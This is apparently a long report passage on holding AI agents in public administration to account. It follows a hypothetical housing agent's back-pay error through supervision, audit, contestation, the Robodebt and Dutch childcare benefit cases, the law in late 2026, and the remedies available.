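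The EU AI Act deals with automation bias mainly by making people aware of it. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns this requirement into practical questions, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can correct an output themselves. It is more useful to ask these questions than to ask whether staff have attended a course. In the University of Washington experiment, even participants who rated the AI as poor moved their decisions towards its preferences, by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions where the AI was severely biased.

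Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that agents make the problem worse because designers and managers make the important judgements before any output exists. They decide what a system may pursue and which trade-offs it may make, and a reviewer at the end sees only the effects. He calls the belief that such a reviewer preserves accountability the "oversight fallacy". His argument fits the choice to leave "regular monthly income" undefined, because checking letters would not undo that choice. It fits Ms K.'s debt less well, because that error was visible in her file and somebody still had to find it.

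### The person who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how reviewers can take the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built and bought it.

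One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. It later emerged that managers had known for weeks about the faulty filters that started the trouble, and had directed staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

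Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that they were blamed out of proportion to the control they had, and that this drew attention away from the designers and managers. Supervisors of an agent could be in the same position. An official who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she approves Ms K.'s debt, her name is in the log, and the agency can tell a journalist that a trained member of staff checked the case, even though she had no say in the agent's permissions, its instructions or the time allowed for each decision.

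A forum can guard against this by asking what the official could see, how long she had and what would have happened if she had rejected the proposal. It should put the same questions to the manager who set the target of 400. Sometimes the official will deserve the blame, for instance if she had an hour to decide and a payslip in front of her, and approved the debt anyway.

### Six German officials

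Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six officials, three from federal agencies, two from state agencies and one from a municipality, to find out how prepared public bodies are to supervise agents. Specialist units, such as those for data protection, could approve or veto digital projects but generally did not follow them up after approval. Only one of the six officials mentioned an AI body with formal authority.

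Several interviewees described the relationship with the specialist units as adversarial. Approval often took many rounds of revision, and some teams cut back a project before showing it to the units, which interviewees called "self-censorship". Staff outside the digital departments had heavy workloads and few technical skills, so they tended to see supervising an imperfect tool as an extra burden. Officials reported better results where experts from different units sat on one steering team or exchanged advice informally.

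Schmitz and colleagues recommend separate monitoring tools for technical teams and subject experts. They also recommend that developers design the screens for supervising a running agent with the officials who will use them, in the language of those officials' work. A housing officer can act on "two payments in May, no evidence that the second will recur" but can do very little with an error code or a token count. Where a procedure is partly manual and automated monitoring cannot follow a case, a person should be able to take over.

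The design of the screens also affects who can fairly answer for the agent. Someone who understood what the screen showed her is much less likely to become a crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over. The paper acknowledges a drawback to leaving most of the supervision to the departments that use agents, though. Staff who work with an agent every day may come to see cases the way it does, which would make them poor judges of it. This is one reason to keep some supervision outside the department.

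The six interviews are suggestive at best, though the paper considers them strong evidence for its hypothesis that existing structures will struggle. All six officials had taken a certificate course on AI that the first author co-ordinated, so they were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. They talked about existing digital projects, and the conclusions about agents are inferred from those. The study also covers only Germany and leaves out the vendors. Its account of how approval works is still plausible, and an agency can easily check whether it applies by asking who last looked at a system after its launch.

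### Three ways to ask

Because an AI agent accepts questions in ordinary language, a supervisor might expect to question it as she would a caseworker. In practice she can do three different things:

| Method | A useful question in Ms K.'s case | What the answer is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the agent during its run | "What evidence do you have that the €525 will recur?" | It may prevent a wrong action, but it is weak evidence of why the agent proposed it |
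| Give a fresh copy only the log | "Which months did the agent request from the register?" | It is a quick reading of the record, which a person can check entry by entry |
| Run altered cases | "Does the result change if the register lists the €525 as a bonus?" | It is the best evidence of what drives the agent's decisions, but not a record of what happened on 4 June |

The first method works only if the software pauses before an action. The model then reads the question as part of its next input, so the question can change what the agent does. If the supervisor asks about the €525, the agent might request the earlier months, discover the error and drop the debt. That would be good for Ms K, but the supervisor would have corrected one case out of 2,000 without learning what the agent does when nobody asks.

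If the agent defends its proposal, the supervisor should check the defence, since a model's explanation of its own behaviour often doesn't reflect what produced that behaviour. The question "Why is this regular income?" also prompts the agent to produce a reason, even if there isn't a good one. A request such as "List each payment and the evidence that it recurs" lets it answer that there is no such evidence.

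Many agents keep nothing from a finished case except stored text, so once a run is over, there may be no agent left to ask. A supervisor who asks about Ms K. in August is talking to a new run, possibly of a newer model, which can only guess unless someone gives it the log. With the log, it is in much the same position as a colleague who reads the file. It can report that the log contains no request for February to April, and it can check hundreds of cases this way overnight. If the supervisor asks why the agent added the payments together, the answer will probably be a plausible theory, and she should label it as a theory.

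A fresh copy of the same model may repeat the original mistake, such as failing to flag two entries for "wages". Using a different model reduces this risk, though models from different developers can share errors. Asking the model for facts that an official can confirm in the log is safer than asking it whether the decision was right.

Altered cases take more preparation, but they are worthwhile when a sample has revealed an error and the agency needs to know how far it extends. A supervisor who found Ms K.'s case could use the log to see what the agent did, altered cases to find out what caused it, and a search of the source data to find the other tenants affected.

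### Public audit

Supervisors work for the agency and may share its interest in a good result. Audit offices are independent of the agency, so they can ask whether supervisors did their job, for example whether the supervisors' monthly samples ever included a tenant with back pay.

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which has more experience with algorithms than most auditors, published an audit framework for them in 2021. It contains questions about governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as access rights, with ethical questions in each area. In 2022 the court used the framework to audit nine algorithms of varying complexity in Dutch public bodies. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. For instance, the police did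 not check for bias in an algorithm that predicted where crimes would occur.

In 2024 the court looked at AI across central government. Seventy organisations reported a total of 433 systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half, and only about 5% appeared in the public algorithm register. An audit office cannot question an agent it doesn't know about, so a complete register is a modest but necessary first step.

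Audits of this kind largely examine whether an organisation has the right controls. That is valuable, because if an agency cannot name the person responsible for its agent, auditors can fail it without examining any cases. But the housing agency could have a named owner, a privacy assessment and secure passwords while its agent still misread back pay, so auditors of agents should also examine outcomes. They should select cases directly from the income register, not from a list supplied by the agency, and run altered cases in a test system. Their report should state which version of the model and instructions they examined, since an update the following week could make the findings obsolete.

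Auditors also need a standard to judge by. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, Karanicolas (2024) criticizes governance rules for using words such as "fair" and "safe" without a proper operational definition. He calls for robust audits of systems that agencies have piloted, and for strategies to deal with failing systems, so that agencies are willing to retire them. A housing agency could commit in advance to a limit, such as no more than 2% wrong decisions in any common type of case. An auditor who found that 20% of back pay decisions were wrong would then not have to argue about whether that was acceptable.

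An audit office normally can't cancel Ms K.'s debt, but it may do more for tenants who never appealed, because it can look for them in the data.

### What supervisors need from the agent

Supervisors can do little of this unless the agency builds it into the agent and the software around it. They first need to be able to select cases by features of the source data, the action taken and the version of the agent. A housing officer should be able to request "all debts opened since the last update for people with two wage payments in one month" without sending a ticket to the vendor.

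For each case they select, supervisors and auditors should be able to read the log in plain language, open the full text behind any entry, and rerun the agent on altered versions of the case without writing code. If a model answers their questions, its answers should point to the log entries that support them, and the software should mark any claim without such support as a guess.

She also needs a way to pause the agent, which is harder to design than it sounds because a pause can interrupt connected actions. If the software had stopped the agent between entries 7 and 8 of its log, Ms K. would have had a lower allowance and no letter explaining why. A pause should therefore let the agent finish or reverse a group of connected actions, and leave tenants' payments at the last correct amount. Santoro recommends automatic pauses when results fall outside the expected range. At the housing agency,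 a sudden doubling of new debts could trigger one at night, when no supervisor is at work.

A manager with 2,000 decisions due each day will hesitate to stop the agent completely, so she should be able to narrow its permissions instead. She might let it keep reading the register and drafting letters but block it from opening debts, or she might exclude only cases with more than one wage payment. The payment and debt systems should enforce the limit, because a model may misread an instruction not to open debts just as it misread the back pay.

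The last requirement is escalation, where the agent passes a case to an official who has the authority and time to decide it. The agent can do this when it lacks evidence, but it will not escalate a case it is wrongly confident about. Fixed rules outside the model should therefore send some cases to an official however confident the agent is, such as those where income has risen sharply in a single month. If such a rule caught 5% of the 2,000 daily decisions and each took 15 minutes, it would require 25 hours of officials' time a day. That is a quarter of the time officials would need to approve every decision, and the official handling Ms K.'s file would have time to ask her for a payslip.

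## How an affected person can contest an agent's action

Officials will miss some wrong decisions, however well the agency chooses which cases they check. Ms K. knows what the €525 was for, and no supervisor or auditor does. But this helps her only if somebody at the agency has to consider what she says.

### What counts as contestation

Contestation is a challenge by an affected person that obliges someone with authority to reconsider an action. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls it a "credible second look" and wants published time limits, access for reviewers, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. Much of what agencies offer unhappy tenants is something else:

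- A complaint is about how the agency behaved. Ms K. could receive a sincere apology for a confusing letter and still owe €630.
- An appeal to a court does oblige someone to look at the decision, but often only at whether it was lawful, and after months of delay. Judges may also send the case back to the agency instead of correcting the amount. Ms K. needs a court in case the agency refuses to listen, but it shouldn't be the first place where she can show her payslip.
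- Advice on how to get a different result next time, which computer scientists call recourse, takes the decision as given. It can help someone whose loan application failed because of an unpaid bill, but not someone whose decision was wrong.

The agency's software has to distinguish challenges from complaints. If Ms K. writes "I am very upset, that money was back pay", a program that sorts letters might file hers as a complaint. An agent that reads incoming mail should treat any message that disputes a fact as a challenge, whatever the sender calls it.

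### From the letter to the refund

To contest a decision, Ms K. must first be told that the agency has acted, that an AI agent made the decision, and how and by when she can object. Knowing that an agent decided tells her that perhaps nobody has looked at her file, and that the agency may not know a fact that is obvious to her. The agent must be able to send a notice for every action that changes someone's position, including a payment cut that the person might otherwise discover on a bank statement. If a letter comes back undelivered, the agent must pass the case to an official before the time limit expires.

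Ms K. then needs the facts and the rule behind the decision. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, people can meaningfully contest a decision only if they can understand the reasons for it. The agent must be able to show her the two payments, the register entry for each, and the rule that one-off payments do not count.

Once she objects, the agency should suspend the debt until someone has reconsidered it. In Germany, an objection generally suspends an administrative decision, whereas in the Netherlands it generally does not. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state may not stop someone's welfare payments before offering a hearing. The agent must be able to stop collection in every connected system, not just mark the debt as disputed in its own system. An Australian Senate inquiry heard about a woman with a brain injury who kept getting calls from debt collectors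 during her appeal, although her file showed that recovery should have paused. Staff eventually explained that a computer made the calls and that nobody could override it.

The monthly cut is harder to suspend. If the agency pays Ms K. the full €620 during a three-month review and she turns out to be wrong, she will owe another €630. The agency should let her choose whether to suspend the cut, because she knows better than anyone whether she can pay her rent with €210 less a month. Some people will object only to gain time, but collecting €630 a few months late does the agency very little harm compared with what an eviction could do to a tenant.

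Somebody also has to correct the income record, or the agent will find two payments labelled "wages" at its next check. The register belongs to another public body, so a housing official probably cannot change the label. The agent must be able to store a verified correction that takes precedence over the register, with the payslip attached, and send it to any agency that received the wrong figure. The GDPR already gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected, to restrict its use while its accuracy is checked and, in most cases, to have recipients told of the correction. The total in the register is accurate, so Ms K. could use the right to correction most easily against the housing agency's own record, which puts her regular income at €1,950.

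The official who reconsiders the case should have the authority to change the result and no part in the original decision. She should recalculate the allowance from the payslip and the law. If she checks only whether the agent's conclusion was reasonable, she may well uphold it, since the register did list both payments as wages. The agent must be able to hand over the complete file and then stop acting on the case, so that its next run does not overwrite her decision.

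The last step is to reverse everything based on the error. Suppose the official decides in Ms K.'s favour after three reduced payments and two repayments of €20.

| What followed from the error | How the agency puts it right |
| --- | --- |
| Three monthly payments of €410 instead of €620 | It restores the allowance and pays her 3 × €210 = €630 |
| A debt of €630 | It cancels the remaining €590 and refunds the €40 she has repaid |
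| The letter of 4 June | It sends a new decision that withdraws the old one |
| A wrong income figure at another agency | It sends the correct figure and asks for a review of any decision that used it |
| Rent arrears and a fee from her landlord | It cannot undo these, but it can compensate her |

Ms K. cannot ask the agency to reverse actions she has never heard of, such as sending her income figure elsewhere. A chronological log does not help much, because it doesn't show which actions depended on which facts. The agent's software must therefore record the facts behind each action, so that an official can search for every action based on the €1,950.

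### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme involved no AI agent, but it shows what can happen when several of these steps fail at once. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government used an automated process to reclaim social security benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) says the government unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.

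The scheme relied on income averaging. The tax office knew what people had earned over a longer period, often a year, but benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The system divided the total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging turns her A$13,000 into A$500 for every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden A$500 each fortnight while on the benefit. Her reports and the tax office's total are both correct, but the resulting debt is false. The housing agent similarly assumed that Ms K. had earned €1,950 in February, March and April.

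The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, compliance officers examined each file and could ask employers for information. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the official finding that recipients now had to explain any discrepancy themselves, for periods up to five years earlier. If they did not, the system treated the averaged figure as their income, raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty. A pilot implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to probably inaccurate debts. The government went ahead and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, partly by taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts.

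People who appealed often won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate, because it was calculated by averaging. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 cases, so it doubted the method 79% of the time. One of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled five times in 2017 that the method was unlawful. But the tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, whose rulings would have been public. Instead it let the individual decisions stand and went on averaging.

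A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal to the cabinet left averaging out and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. In 2017 two departments misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme.

The government refunded or cancelled the debts. In November 2020 it settled a class action for about A$112 million, and the Federal Court approved the settlement the following June. The claimants reopened the case after the royal commission published new evidence, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 claimants have registered. They can choose a fixed payment, usually A$1,750 if the government had taken money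 from them, or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the claimants' law firm, Gordon Legal, is administering the settlement and expects to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

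Early letters did not clearly explain averaging, so people lacked the facts and the rule from the start. Reconsideration was available and worked quite well for those who reached it. The most damaging gap was in the last step, because each successful appeal reversed one debt but left the method in use. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed several of these gaps in its 57 recommendations. It recommended that Services Australia, which now runs the benefits system, not collect a debt during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it. It also recommended that departments have a system for identifying important tribunal rulings and that the tribunal publish them.

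Better procedures alone would not have been enough. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* argues that people decided on Robodebt and that automated data-matching only made it possible. Senior officials had the rulings and chose to ignore them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. For years, parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs had to repay the entire year's benefit. A parent who had received €12,000 and lacked proof of a €300 payment could owe the whole €12,000. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

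Software helped select the families. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and the officials who checked the highest-scoring ones received no explanation of the scores. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality as a risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 fined it €2.75 million for this and related violations.

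In 2017, the National Ombudsman investigated the cases of 232 families whose benefit the tax authority had stopped because it suspected fraud at a childminding agency. The authority had not told parents clearly which evidence was missing, and it took far too long to deal with their objections. Other parents could not get an ordinary repayment plan because the authority had classified them as acting with intent or gross negligence.

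Parents could appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, but the court held that the law required full repayment. It changed its position only in October 2019 and later admitted that it had applied the strict reading for too long. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a month later. By 2025 there were around 40,000 recognised victims, who each receive at least €30,000.

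These parents lacked a clear statement of the facts against them, and without suspension they lost their childcare money while they waited. Reconsideration failed for a different reason than in Australia, because the judges had the authority to help but believed the law did not let them order a smaller repayment. Ms K. needs only a reviewer who will read a payslip, but someone whose debt is valid and far out of proportion to their mistake needs a reviewer who may also depart from a harsh rule. Improving an AI agent cannot give the reviewer that power.

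### The law in late 2026

Several governments now have rules specifically for automated decisions.

| Rule | Does the agency have to tell the person? | Can the person have a human decide? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU: Article 22 of the GDPR | Yes | Yes, if the decision was solely automated |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Yes | Yes, if no human was meaningfully involved |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes, before the decision | At the two highest of four impact levels, a human must make the final decision |
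| US: memorandum M-25-21 | Not individually | Yes, for high-impact AI, where appropriate |
| Australia: Privacy Act, from 10 December 2026 | Only in a general privacy policy | This rule gives no such right |
| Western Australia: privacy law, since 1 July 2026 | Yes | People can request it |

The European, British, Canadian and American rules all leave it to other laws whether a challenge suspends the decision.

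Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, and public bodies mostly rely on the legal authorisation. The article spells out the rights to obtain human intervention, be heard and contest the decision only for the contract and consent exceptions. But in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide these safeguards too.

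*SCHUFA* also affects agencies that have officials approve an agent's proposals. A bank had refused a woman a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a housing agency probably could not avoid Article 22 by having an official approve each case in a few seconds.

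In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations where solely automated decisions are allowed. The list would still include decisions authorised by law, so little would change for benefits agencies. The amendment in force since July 2026 changed the AI Act and left Article 22 as it was.

The UK has moved further from the original rule. Since February 2026, organisations there have been allowed to automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards. Stricter conditions apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. If they set a low standard, many people could lose the right to a human review because an official had glanced at their case.

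Under Canada's directive, federal departments assess the impact of their own systems with a questionnaire, and the result determines how much human involvement each system needs. This is a practical way to focus effort on serious decisions, but a department has an incentive to give answers that keep its agent in a lower-impact category.

The American memorandum, from April 2025, covers federal AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. People affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum replaced M-24-10, whose safeguards, as Abiri lists them, included notice as well as human consideration and remedies. Without individual notice, someone in Ms K.'s position might not realise there was an automated decision to appeal against. The memorandum also instructs agencies, whereas a statute could give people rights they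 could enforce in court.

Australia has done little since the royal commission. The *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from the national privacy regulator (OAIC), acknowledges that the new federal duty gives people no right to contest a decision or request information about it. They can still use ordinary administrative appeals, but they first have to know about the automation. When the regulator looked at 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only 17% disclosed on the relevant part of their websites that they did so. That authority is also scattered across 46 instances of primary legislation, some with safeguards and some without, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government*.

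A similar dispute arose in aged care. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that since 1 November 2025, human assessors have been unable to override an algorithm that classifies older people's needs for care at home. According to Aged Care Guide, reviewers changed or set aside 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on (59%) and upheld the other 92. People withdrew another 215 requests for review. Those who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong decision, so the algorithm's overall error rate is probably much lower. Still, assessors might have prevented many of these errors if they had been allowed to override the algorithm.

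The Ombudsman began an investigation in April, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported it. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reports that the Senate, against the government's wishes, passed a bill to restore the override, and that the minister then promised human oversight of contested decisions. Kate Chaney MP objects in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the resulting fix covers only "clearly incorrect" cases. That standard would be enough for Ms K., who has a payslip, but not for someone whose needs are a matter of judgement.

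Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill in September that would require human override for high-risk decisions and a right to fast review across the federal government. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reported in July that the government is preparing its own framework. For now, one of the few general checks comes when parliament considers a new law. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns that Senate committees will ask whether a system might inflexibly apply preset criteria to decisions that need individual judgement.

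### Designing for contestation

Legal rights are of limited use if the software cannot carry out what a reviewer decides. The legal scholar Marco Almada argued in 2019 that designers should plan for human intervention from the beginning, much as the GDPR requires them to plan for data protection. He called this contestability by design. For the housing agent, it means building the verified correction and the search for dependent actions before the agent handles its first case. Adding them later would be difficult, because the old logs would not show which facts each action was based on.

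In *The Right to Contest AI*, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021) ask how detailed such a right should be. Lawmakers can set a broad standard, such as Article 22's right to contest, or write precise rules. They can also limit the right to a procedure or add a substantive entitlement, such as a right to a correct result. A broad standard suits varied decisions but leaves each organisation to define what a challenge involves. American law on credit card bills sets precise rules. The card company must acknowledge a written dispute within 30 days, resolve it within two billing cycles and not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Ms K. would be better off if her rent had the same protection.

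Kars Alfrink and colleagues reviewed the research in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022) and identified five features of contestable systems:

- safeguards built into the system against harmful behaviour
- ways for people to influence a decision as the system makes it
- explanations
- a way to request human review
- tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system

The framework also includes six development practices, among them monitoring after launch and third-party oversight. It is a useful checklist, but the paper derives it from the literature and does not test whether systems built this way produce fewer wrong decisions. The framework's second feature could help Ms K. the most. If the agent had asked her, before acting, whether the €525 was a one-off payment, she would have had nothing to contest.

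### Review by a second AI agent

An agency with thousands of challenges may want another AI agent to decide them. That would not satisfy the law where it requires human intervention, as in the EU and the UK. The idea is still reasonable, because a second agent could respond within minutes and would not get tired, and human officials sometimes just defer to the original result.

If the second agent is a copy of the first and has only the register to go on, it may well repeat the mistake. A different model that also reads the payslip has a much better chance of spotting the back pay. But no person would have exercised judgement on Ms K.'s objection, and if the second agent rejected it, the agency could again offer her only an agent's explanation.

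The agency could let the second agent accept challenges but not reject them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 challenges are justified, and the agent accepts 300 of these along with 30 that are unjustified. Officials then decide the remaining 670, which is a third less work, and can still help the 100 people with justified challenges who would have lost if the agent's decisions were final. The 30 mistaken acceptances would cost €18,900 if each concerned a debt of €630. But the agency should cap the amount at stake in challenges the agent can accept, because people would soon learn what kind of forged payslip it accepts.

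### People who never appeal

The tribunal made 545 decisions on averaging, about one for every 800 people with an unlawful Robodebt. Some of the others paid because they assumed the government was right or thought a small debt was not worth contesting. Even when people are entitled to money, only some claim it. The number of people who registered for the new compensation is less than a third of the number with unlawful debts.

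The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended more face-to-face help and more social workers. It also recommended that the government consider the role of community legal centres when deciding their funding, and that staff record circumstances that make it hard for someone to respond. These measures would bring more people into the process, but many would still not object.

The agency has to be careful about what it infers from silence. A tenant who does not reply may be ill or have moved house, so her silence is weak evidence that she earned more than she reported. Under Robodebt, people who did not reply got a debt. When the evidence is unclear, an agent should instead pass the case to an official who can ask the employer. People who stay silent can also benefit from other people's challenges, but only if the agency checks whether the same mistake affected them.

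### When citizens have agents too

AI can make objecting much easier. A tenant could photograph a decision letter and have her own AI agent find the error, write the objection and send it. This would help many people who never appeal, but agencies might not cope with the number of objections. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have already drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

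Suppose the housing agency makes 2,000 decisions a day and 1% of them are challenged. If each challenge takes an official half an hour, officials need 10 hours a day to handle them all. If citizens' agents raise the share to 15%, officials need 150 hours, which is more than the 100 hours they would need to check every decision for three minutes before it went out. The agency would lose much of what it saved by using its own agent.

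A fee for objections would reduce their number, but it would mostly deter people with little money. It would be fairer to require that each challenge name the disputed fact or rule, and that the person confirm the facts, since their agent might have invented some. The agency also has to know that the agent acts for that person, and Estonia's planned digital identities for agents could help. Software can then group challenges by the disputed fact, so that one official decides, for example, all the challenges about back pay in a single week.

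If 200 tenants object to the same misreading, the agency should look for a fault in its own agent before it blames the tenants' agents. It could avoid many of these challenges by writing clear letters and checking with the tenant before it acts.

### When one case is not enough

An individual challenge can expose a systematic error, but an agency can prevent this by conceding the case. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt under the Robodebt scheme in the Federal Court. The government recalculated the debt as zero, so the court no longer had a reason to rule on income averaging. Deanna Amato brought a second test case, and in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

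Finding some errors, such as a bias towards tenants with familiar surnames, requires comparing many cases, but a tenant has access only to her own. Tenants' associations and other groups are better placed to demand the data and pay an expert to analyse it.

Courts can hear a challenge to a whole system before anyone has proved a mistake in an individual case. In 2020, a coalition of civil society groups persuaded a Dutch court to strike down the legal basis for SyRI, a system that scored people's risk of benefit fraud. The GDPR lets each EU country decide whether non-profit organisations can bring data protection claims without a mandate from a particular person.

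Class actions can win compensation for people who could not afford to sue alone, but they are a slow and expensive way to find an error. In the new Robodebt settlement, legal costs, administration and the litigation funder's commission could come to A$108.5 million. Compensation also arrives long after people have lost their savings or their homes.

An agency could respond much sooner by watching for challenges that succeed for the same reason. Suppose its agent misreads back pay in four cases a day, and one in ten of the affected tenants challenges the decision successfully. The agency could set a rule that five successful challenges about the same kind of payment automatically block the agent from opening debts in such cases. The block would then take effect after about 13 working days, when roughly 50 tenants had received wrong decisions. This would work only if reviewers recorded why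 each challenge succeeded. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should decide whether to lift the block, because that team has the most to gain from treating the five cases as a coincidence.

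## Consequences, and decisions an agent should not take

Blocking an agent from opening debts is only one possible consequence when a forum finds fault with its conduct. Bovens arranges consequences by how formal they are, from fines and criminal penalties to bad publicity. For an AI agent, arranging them by purpose is more useful, because a measure that gets Ms K. her money back may not protect the next tenant, and a measure that does may not punish anyone.

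| Purpose | What it could mean in Ms K.'s case | On whom it falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repair for the person | Cancelling the debt, refunding her and paying compensation | The agency, which may recover the cost from the vendor if the contract allows it |
| Correction of the agent | Defining "regular monthly income", or retraining the model | The agent, though the agency and the vendor do the work |
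| Prevention | Suspending the agent or withdrawing its permission to open debts | The agent, while officials take over its work |
| Deterrence | A fine, a contract penalty, or discipline for a manager who ignored warnings | The agency, the vendor or the officials |
| Public censure | A critical ombudsman's report, or hard questions to the minister | The agency and its officials, and the vendor if the report names it |

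Repair should come first and should not depend on the rest, since the agency can cancel Ms K.'s debt before anyone knows whose fault it was.

Deterrence is harder to direct at whoever could have prevented the fault. A fine on a housing agency comes out of public money, possibly the money for housing allowances, and the manager who caused the problem may never notice it. A contract penalty for each wrong debt affects the vendor more directly, but it can deter only faults the vendor could have prevented. Disciplining a manager makes sense if she allowed the agent to open debts without testing it first. If she tested it properly and it later failed in a new way, disciplining her would mostly teach her colleagues to avoid signing anything.

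### Stopping an agent without punishing it

There is little point in punishing an AI agent, because nobody can rely on it to respond to a penalty. Restricting what it can do can prevent harm however it responds. When a licensing authority takes away the driving licence of someone who has started having seizures, it makes the roads safer without accusing the driver of anything, whether or not he regrets his driving. Similarly, an agent that can no longer open debts can't do harm by opening them, provided the debt system enforces the limit.

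Suspending an agent stops its errors immediately, even if nobody yet knows their cause, but it also stops its correct decisions. If officials took 15 minutes over each of the agent's 2,000 daily decisions, they would need 500 hours a day, so few agencies could keep a busy agent suspended for long. Reducing the agent's permissions is much less disruptive.

Retraining deals with the cause, but its effect is the least certain. A model retrained to treat extra payments with caution may start to miss real pay rises, so the agency has to test it on ordinary cases as well as the ones it got wrong. Many agencies can't retrain a vendor's model and would have to rewrite the instructions or move the classification of payments into ordinary code. A sensible agency would reduce the agent's permissions on the day it discovers the error, and restore them only after the corrected agent has passed its tests.

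### Retiring the agent to escape blame

This makes it easy for an agency to get rid of a culprit. It could announce that it has withdrawn HA-2, and many journalists would consider the story finished. Six months later it could introduce HA-3, with the same permissions and with "regular monthly income" still undefined. A dismissed official could take the agency to an employment tribunal and describe what her managers had told her to do, but the agency faces no such challenge from HA-2. If the agency deletes the model version and the logs, it also destroys the evidence against itself.

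The objection is a good reason for a forum not to accept retirement as an answer, but an agency can still retire a faulty agent. The forum can address its findings to the agency and to the official who granted each permission, since both remain after the agent is retired. It can order the agency to preserve the records and a working copy of the old version until every case is closed. It can also require the successor to pass the cases that its predecessor failed. Under these conditions, retirement protects tenants without ending the inquiry. However, a forum cannot keep newspapers interested, so some agencies will still escape further press scrutiny by announcing that they have retired the agent.

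### One error in 1,000 households

Suppose the housing agency's agent makes 500,000 decisions a year. Back pay occurs in 1% of them and the agent gets 20% of those wrong, each time with the same result as for Ms K.:

- 500,000 × 1% = 5,000 decisions that involve back pay
- 5,000 × 20% = 1,000 households with a wrong decision
- 1,000 × €630 = €630,000 in false debts

The monthly cuts come on top of this, at €210,000 for every month in which all 1,000 remain in force.

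If one in ten of these households challenges the debt successfully, and the agency corrects only those cases, it cancels €63,000 and keeps its claim to the other €567,000. An agency that handles each appeal politely and promptly can still gain from its own mistake. A forum that upholds Ms K.'s challenge should therefore require the agency to look for everyone else, in roughly this order:

1. The reviewer records why the challenge succeeded, in a form that software can search, such as "one-off payment counted as regular income".
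2. Engineers run altered cases to find out what triggers the error, and which versions of the agent make it.
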